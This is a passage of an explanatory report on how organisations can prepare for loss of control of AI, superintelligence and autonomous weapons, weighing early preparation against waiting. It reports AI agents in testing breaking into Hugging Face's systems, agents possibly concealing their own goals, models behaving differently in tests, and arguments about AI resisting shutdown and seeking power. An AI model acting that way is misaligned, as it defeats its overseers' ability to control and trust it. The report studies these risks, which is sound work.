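# Preparing organisations for longer-term AI risks such as superintelligence and autonomous weapons

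## The risks, the organisations and the disagreement

Long-term AI risks are severe harms that scientists, officials or AI companies have publicly warned AI could cause, but that have not yet occurred at scale. Public debate is mostly about the risk that people lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and the risk that armed forces let machines choose whom to attack. Preparing for either means spending money and staff time now on tests, contracts, laws, shutdown procedures and rehearsals whose value nobody can yet measure. Organisations therefore disagree about when to begin, how much to spend, and whether the effort comes at the expense of people AI already harms.

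### Superintelligence, AGI and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though definitions vary. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament's upper house, defines it as AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, uses a looser definition, intellect beyond human capability, which a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at much else might meet.

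Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Planners care about AGI mostly because it might lead to superintelligence. A system able to do the work of AI researchers could help to build a better system, which could then help to build a better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could bring superintelligence soon after AGI.

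In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks, published the best-known warning about superintelligence, a petition to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon all signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill with the same aim, the news site Common Dreams reported.

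Executives have also raised concerns. On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems 1,000 times more capable than themselves. The statistician Will Fithian quickly pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

Governments have preferred to speak of control. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot promptly stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives a wider definition, used by a scientific panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Under that definition, it is enough that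 people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The House of Lords Library separates active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from a passive kind, in which people stop overseeing a system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. People stopped the breach, so it does not meet the severe definition. The United Nations panel still found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel offered a mundane explanation, that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity, and a more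 serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict severe loss of control, but only seven months earlier Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of this kind and could not yet operate alone for long.

Official warnings began earlier but have come faster since then. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the attending countries declared that "unintended issues of control" could create substantial risks. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, but made clear that this did not mean Hollywood scenarios. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), insisting that AI remain under human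 direction, oversight and control. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Britain and France did sign the next one, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). In it, on 9 November, leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, listed loss of control among the risks they would manage together. Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither document uses the words "superintelligence" or "AGI", or mentions autonomous weapons.

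### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person may still decide to launch it but doesn't choose the particular target, so a drone that a pilot steers remotely is not an autonomous weapon. Partly autonomous weapons are already in use. For example, once an operator has picked a target, some drones keep homing in on it even after jamming cuts the radio link.

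A House of Lords committee titled its December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems *Proceed with caution*. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against "killer robots", the popular name for autonomous weapons, in his farewell address to world leaders in September 2026. At a New York forum the same month, sponsored by six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

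### The trouble with "long-term"

Writers on AI commonly sort its problems into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the two labels apart and found four different things inside them:

- capabilities: whether the problem comes from today's AI or from something much more advanced;
- impacts: whether the effects are immediate or far off;
- certainty: how well anyone understands the problem;
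- extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term by one and long-term by another. Biased software is near-term by capability because it is already in use, but long-term by impact because it could widen inequality for generations. The surveyed literature treated autonomous weapons as a *near-term* issue, alongside data privacy and self-driving car accidents.

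The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey evidence that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone see the real dispute as being about how important and how tractable the problem is today.

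By late 2026, "long-term" is least accurate as a description of when these risks might arrive. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) cites Hinton as saying that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, had given a subjective estimate that an AI takeover could come within 18 months. In 2025, leading companies were telling the public that they would reach AGI within the decade. Planners who take "long-term" literally may put superintelligence in the wrong budget cycle.

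Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, instead call risks from deployed systems "proximate" and those that grow with more capable systems "structural". They make this distinction partly because a national regulator can do something about disinformation but little, on its own, about concentrated AI power. "Long-term risk" remains usable if it means a harm that people have publicly warned of but that has not yet occurred at scale, regardless of when they expect it.

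### Lead time and irreversible failure

Superintelligence and autonomous weapons are very different technologies, but the case for planning for them together rests on lead time, the time from deciding on a protective measure to having it working. In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and repeated the promise after taking office. The House of Lords Library found that the government had published no bill by January 2026. Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, the signatories in Paris were still committing themselves to establish a common framework for evaluating models. A firm can withdraw an AI agent's access to its payment system in an afternoon, but treaties, testing standards and staff who know how to inspect a model take years to put in place.

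Failure may also be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, which is by definition impossible after a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. Failures of autonomous weapons are usually smaller in scale, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong people, and a design that has spread to many armies is hard to withdraw. The possibility of permanent harm does not make the worst outcomes likely. Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others consider such catastrophes implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

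### Who has to decide

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most direct influence. They choose what to train, how to test it, when to release it, and whether to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In Paris the developers promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. That wording excludes copies made from published weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot shut those copies down. Developers also cannot fully predict how a model will behave, and if one company holds back, its rivals can still go ahead.

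Most organisations are deployers, meaning they use other companies' AI. A hospital or a bank cannot change how its supplier trained a model, and it may have no way of telling whether the model is misaligned, that is, prone to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended. But it does control where the model is used and what it is allowed to do. Bengio and colleagues highlight how critical the processes involving the AI are, its access to things like the internet and cloud computing, and its permissions to run code or move money. A chatbot that can only answer questions about deliveries has few ways to cause serious harm, whatever is wrong with the underlying model, but the same model would have more if it were authorised to rent cloud servers.

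Regulators can require testing and incident reporting, assign liability, protect whistleblowers and keep products off their markets. But they do not build the systems, and they rely heavily on companies for information about them. Their powers are also weaker outside their own countries. Iluobe and Selvan describe this problem in Africa, where people mostly use frontier AI and governments have little say in how it is made. An international institution might help, but at the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

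Armed forces decide which weapons to buy, which functions to leave to software and under what orders a commander may activate the weapons. Their suppliers decide what to build, what limits to build in and which contracts to refuse. Neither can control which weapons an adversary uses, and a supplier loses much of its influence once the customer has the weapon. A frontier developer that sells its model to a defence ministry has to answer both sets of questions.

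### Harms that AI already causes

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, holds more than 1,000 in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, Grey and Segerie report. The main kinds of present harm are easy to illustrate:

- Discrimination: the Dutch tax authority's system for flagging risky childcare benefit claims used applicants' nationality as an indicator. The country's data protection authority fined it in 2021.
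- Fraud: in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to impersonate colleagues.
- Wrong advice: Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.
- Political deception: altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, according to Iluobe and Selvan.
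- Surveillance: prisons in the United States have used AI to monitor inmates' telephone calls.

People also use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues caution that for most AI risks, there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are. This makes it harder for anyone to set priorities, including those who would put present harms first.

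### Three positions

People who want to plan now argue that measures take time to prepare. If a measure takes four years and the danger might arrive in three, waiting for proof risks having it too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

People who argue for waiting take the first half of that dilemma seriously. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, so he did not see how anyone could work on the problem productively. The comparison is weaker now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems. His point about productive work has held up better, because a safeguard for today's models may be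 useless against their successors.

Others put present harms first. The scholar Kate Crawford wrote in 2016 that fears about AI threatening humanity were a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Common Dreams reported that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to Wang's post in 2026 by denying that superintelligence was coming and saying that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. Prioritising present harms doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. As Prunkl and Whittlestone observe, someone who believes that society owes most to its worst-off members has reason to work on fairness and social justice whatever they expect of future AI.

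These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about values. Evidence can help answer how fast AI will improve and whether early safeguards will still work, but it cannot settle how much weight to give people alive today against those who come later. An organisation also does not have to give the same answer for every risk. An army buying drones this year has to decide now how much targeting to leave to software, while a retailer with a customer-service chatbot can reasonably focus mostly on wrong answers and fraud.

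## Deciding whether to start now or wait

A bank deciding whether to spend money this year faces the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described for policymakers. It has to weigh the risk of paying for a useless measure against the risk of being unprepared.

Rules adopted early can become outdated, as those based on training compute show. Some require stricter risk management for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also get better results by giving a trained model more computing power while it works on an answer, so a model can stay under the threshold and still be more capable than the people who drafted the rule expected. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, much faster than legislators can revise a rule.

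Waiting also doesn't always produce the evidence an organisation needs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models also do worse in tests than elsewhere, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. An organisation that decides to wait should at least write down what evidence would change its mind and who could produce it.

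### Mosca's inequality

Computer security specialists have a rule of thumb for this kind of decision, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. It concerns quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) warned that they would break the public-key cryptography then in use, which protects bank payments and private messages, and that replacing it would be "neither easy nor fast".

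The rule compares three periods:

- X, the number of years the data must stay secret;
- Y, the number of years the organisation needs to change its systems;
- Z, the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

If X + Y is greater than Z, the organisation is already late.

X and Y are added together because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it years later ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Suppose a clinic must keep each record secret for ten years (X) and needs eight years to change its systems (Y). It will create vulnerable records until year eight, and the last of them must stay secret until year 18. If somebody can break the encryption in year 15, the records created between years five and eight will be exposed too early. The clinic should still switch, because each year sooner it finishes protects another year of records.

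For AI risks, Y becomes the time needed to put the protective measure in place, and X becomes the length of the commitments the organisation keeps making until then. Suppose a hospital signs five-year contracts for AI agents that order supplies and book operations, and needs two years to agree safer contract terms and train staff to manage without the agents. An agent contracted just before the safer terms are ready could still be running on the old terms in year seven. If such agents might begin acting against their operators' wishes in year five, the hospital should have started preparing two years ago.

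Nobody knows when, or whether, that will happen, but the hospital knows its own two figures and can reduce them. A right to suspend the agents at 30 days' notice would cut the five years to one month.

The case for waiting is stronger here than with encryption, because nobody can take back stolen data, whereas a hospital can renegotiate a contract or pay to get out of it. An organisation should therefore count the length of a commitment only up to the point where it could afford to leave.

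### The switch to quantum-resistant encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Organisations have been moving to it for years, and the move is a fair test of Mosca's rule. Eviden's *What is post-quantum cryptography?* cites a rough estimate by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that a small or medium-sized organisation needs eight to nine years. At that pace, an organisation that started when Mosca gave his warning in late 2015 would have finished by 2024, and one that starts now would finish in 2034 or 2035.

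MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA and two other US agencies also stated that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements are compatible because, under Mosca's rule, an organisation can already be late in making the switch long before it is in any danger.

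Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. But both companies moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish sooner.

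Organisations that started early were preparing for quantum computers, but their preparations also protected them when the threat came from AI, because the new standards rest on different mathematics. By December 2026, 73% of the human traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare had post-quantum protection, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Waiting for public proof would not have served other organisations well. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and they are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so an organisation such as a water company has to take the warning on trust.

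The NSA was especially concerned about equipment because organisations commit to it for a long time. The mechanisms that check a device's built-in software can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so anyone who buys unprotected hardware now may have to replace it later at considerable cost. Buyers can avoid this by requiring protected hardware in their next purchase order, years before they complete the rest of the switch.

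The case also offers some support for waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish within about seven months work that they had planned to complete years from now, though they have not done so yet. An organisation with enough good engineers may therefore be able to make up for lost time. Early adopters can also choose the wrong replacement. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but anybody who had rushed to adopt HAWK would have had to switch twice. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the official post-quantum standards. MeriTalk reported that, according to experts, it fell far short of breaking either.

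Partly for this reason, the NSA wants systems to have "cryptographic agility", meaning enough spare memory and processing power to run new algorithms when the current ones fail. It also told operators to list everywhere they depend on cryptography, and to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix immediately. The list is a no-regret measure, one worth taking even if the long-term risk never materialises, because it is useful in almost any security failure.

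Organisations preparing for loss of control have a harder decision because they are less sure of the remedy. Mosca wrote in 2015 that viable options existed, but there is no equivalent replacement for a misaligned model. Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An organisation can use Mosca's inequality to work out whether it is late, but not whether its planned measure will work.

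### What a year of waiting is worth

If a measure might not work, waiting to find out has some value. A made-up example shows how to weigh that value against the risk of delay. A company is considering a safeguard that costs £1m and takes three years to put in place, to guard against a harm that would cost it £200m. The chance that the harm arrives before the safeguard is ready is 5% if work begins now and 8% if it begins in a year. There is also a 30% chance that a year's evidence will show the safeguard to be useless, and a company that had waited would then not buy it.

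Waiting saves money only if the safeguard turns out to be useless, so the average saving is 0.3 × £1m, or £0.3m. If the safeguard would have worked, waiting adds three percentage points to the risk of a loss, at an average cost of 0.7 × 0.03 × £200m, or £4.2m. The company should therefore start now. It would do better to wait if the possible loss were less than about £14m, the point at which the average cost equals the average saving.

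The break-even loss depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Waiting costs | Waiting saves | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £4.2m | £0.3m | £14m |
| The company can stop after a year, with a third of the money spent | £4.2m | £0.1m | £5m |
| A useless safeguard ends up costing £10m because it is hard to remove | £4.2m | £3m | £143m |
| A year's delay adds 0.3 percentage points of risk instead of 3 | £0.42m | £0.3m | £143m |

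Starting early is much safer when a company can stop later. A company that starts now and reviews the project after a year has the same evidence as one that waited, and if it stops then, it loses only what it has spent. The evidence dilemma is worst when stopping is hard, for instance because a whole industry has reorganised around a rule that does not work.

The example also shows roughly how sceptical someone has to be to prefer waiting. Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could work productively on problems with AI that did not yet exist. With £200m at stake and the other figures unchanged, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of the safeguard proving useless exceeds about 86%. A chance that high is believable for a detailed plan to contain a superintelligence of unknown design, but much less believable for a procedure to switch off the AI agents a company already uses.

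These sums assume that the safeguard prevents the whole loss once it is ready, and that one year is enough to settle whether it works. They also compare starting now only with starting next year, so they cannot show that the safeguard is worth buying at all. The probabilities are guesses, but a company can still get some use out of the sums by trying a wide range of probabilities and seeing whether its decision changes.

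### The cost of being unprepared

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they did not calculate either. They cited the scale of the possible harm, which in their view includes an irreversible loss of control, and the example of climate change, which people took decades to acknowledge and confront. In effect, they believe the possible loss is far larger than it would plausibly need to be to justify preparing now.

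For society as a whole, starting now is easily justified if the chance of such a loss is more than tiny. For a single firm it may not be, because much of the harm would fall on other people. A developer whose model helps criminals to attack hospitals does not pay the hospitals' full losses, so waiting may be the better choice for the developer even when it is not for society. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues describes this as a market failure. This gives regulators a reason to make their own decision about timing rather than leave it to the firms.

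Preparing too early can also be expensive. The 2024 paper called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That money has other good uses, so the claim that early preparation costs comparatively little needs more support than the paper gave.

The paper's advice on government is easier to defend, because it separates preparing to act from acting. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to build up expert staff and legal powers straight away, including the power to halt development of a dangerous system. Strict requirements would take effect only when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Until regulation was ready, companies would publish "if-then" commitments stating what they would do if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their models.

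They also wanted developers to have to show that their systems are safe. This takes less work for less capable systems, so the work grows with the danger and does not depend on anyone's forecast. An organisation that follows this advice starts early on whatever takes longest, usually finding people and obtaining legal authority, and waits to impose restrictions that would be expensive if the danger never came.

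### What to leave to later AI

Another reason to wait is that better AI may soon do the work more cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take this seriously because they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research enormously, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a few years. On one view, people should therefore work only on preventing misalignment for now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

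MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, spending more today on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. But they give several reasons why other work cannot wait.

Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and if that group also controlled a later superintelligence, the superintelligence would not help anyone else. Some preparation also takes time that greater intelligence may not shorten much, such as negotiating a treaty, setting up an institution or teaching people what they need to know. Early decisions can also set precedents. The last significant agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, and the norms states are now forming on autonomous weapons could affect how far countries build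 up drone armies later.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

An organisation can use the same reasoning to decide which of its own measures can wait. A software company might put off a line-by-line review of old code if it expects AI to do the job better in two years. It should not put off training staff to run a critical process by hand, or settling who may order a shutdown, because people have to learn and agree on these things at their own pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse add an easily overlooked task, arranging to use better AI when it comes. Otherwise, procurement rules and worries about data privacy could prevent officials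 from using it when they need it most.

Treaties and training are slow whether or not there is an intelligence explosion, so the argument for starting them early depends less on fast progress than the argument for leaving technical work to later AI. Leaving that work makes sense only if the later AI is much better and people can trust it. Someone who doubts that AI will improve quickly therefore has less reason to postpone it.

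### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they consider the median outcome, in which AI resembles earlier technologies. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades". He judged that the world was on track in preparing for catastrophic risks but still had work to do.

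Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. They object to drastic interventions that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control. They think such interventions would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that any defence requires, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking some steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control. Most organisations can start on the skills and the generally useful steps now. Good backups and staff who understand the organisation's AI systems, for example, also help after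 an ordinary software failure.

According to the same summary, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that probabilities of AI risk have a real basis, since nobody has the kind of records insurers use to set prices. This is a fair objection to the 5%, 8% and 30% in the example above. A cheap measure that an organisation can abandon is worth starting across a wide range of guesses, so the objection matters less there than for an expensive restriction that is worth imposing only if particular guesses are right.

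The discoveries in cryptography make slow adoption less reassuring. New technologies usually change the world only as fast as people and firms adopt them, but these weaknesses mattered without anyone adopting anything new, because researchers at two companies found them in systems already in use around the world. The response, however, was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The US government urged everyone to upgrade their defences and did not call for a halt to the research.

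*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. When people with opposite views of AI support the same measure, an organisation can start on it without first working out who is right.

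### Doubts about AI takeover

Some philosophers question whether there is good reason to expect the worst outcome. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one of the main arguments that AI will take over. The argument is that power is useful for achieving a great many goals, so advanced AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek it, and some would end up disempowering humanity.

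Thorstad thinks this moves too quickly from what is useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would find power useful.

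People who make the stronger claim often point to mistakes in training. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but does not think they show anything close to the degree of misalignment the claim requires, partly because today's language models understand instructions far better than those simple agents did. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour for research to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to how a model would behave with real tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

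Thorstad's reply to the mathematical version of the argument is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model, most of the ways an agent could value different outcomes would lead it to avoid being shut down, because shutdown closes off its options. Thorstad answers that we can learn little about which values training will produce by counting the possible ones. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the road, but that doesn't mean a person who helps her could easily have been a robber. Besides, an AI system might resist shutdown without wanting to rule the world.

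For most organisations, though, an AI system that resists shutdown would itself be a serious problem. If its operators cannot promptly stop it, they have lost control, whatever its goals. Thorstad's paper therefore bears mainly on the most extreme risk, and he argues only that the leading arguments do not establish that risk, not that it is impossible. He thinks policymakers' present level of concern needs a correspondingly strong argument.

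Doubts like these would reduce the extra risk from delay in the worked example. Cutting that risk to a tenth raises the break-even loss from £14m to £143m, enough to make many firms wait. The same cut would make no difference to a calculation about human extinction, where the loss is so great that almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution. That is a good reason not to base expensive, hard-to-reverse steps on such a calculation alone. An organisation that finds Thorstad persuasive can hold off on measures that only the risk of an AI takeover would justify. It should still test its shutdown procedures and limit what its AI agents can reach, because ordinary faults and intruders are reason enough.

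## Whether long-term planning takes attention from present harms

Many people who would put present harms first also believe that planning for long-term risks makes those harms worse by drawing attention or resources away from them. Kate Crawford was making this distraction claim in 2016, and it became common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* soon wrote that "narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

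Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected examples of the claim from the press. Its supporters turn out to be worried about several different things:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction may worry less about bias or fraud. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the idea "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".
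- Lawmakers' time: legislators who are busy with future AI may never get round to today's. The *Nature* editors thought doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted current problems to have everyone's full attention.
- Money and staff: Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources as well as legislators.
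- Methods of reasoning: some ways of comparing risks put extinction above everything else, whatever the present harm. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, made this case for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making.

Each of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

### Public concern

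The best evidence is about public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They filed their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not quietly change them afterwards.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

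Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines did have an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If extinction distracts people, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They mostly did not:

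| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
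| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will look true by luck.

Only one of the seven changes was negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. The only change that clearly passed the threshold was an increase. In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capabilities.

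These experiments measured the effect of five headlines in one sitting, and years of alarming news might work differently. They also measured concern rather than how people use limited time. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same day, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the long-term discussion was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems.

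Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who sees AI as a normal technology, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong to think that attention to long-term risks distracts from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety had benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate.

Messages about extinction may also be too unpersuasive to take much attention from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of the six themes. But messages about inequality and mental health also did poorly, so respondents did not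 simply favour present concerns over future ones.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand more regulation of AI. They take extinction seriously and recommend talking about jobs and children because it could build support for laws that reduce the larger risks too. This is almost the reverse of the distraction claim, since it uses present harms to win attention for long-term ones. A trade union invited to join such a campaign should ask what the resulting law would do for its members.

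Extinction does not seem to dominate news coverage of AI risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage across countries and political leanings, and found that the safety and failures of AI systems were among the less-covered kinds of risk. Misinformation appeared in about a fifth of the articles on AI risk from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. When right-leaning outlets covered AI safety, though, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

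### Lawmakers' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that long-term risks distract individuals from present harms, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that are already well documented.

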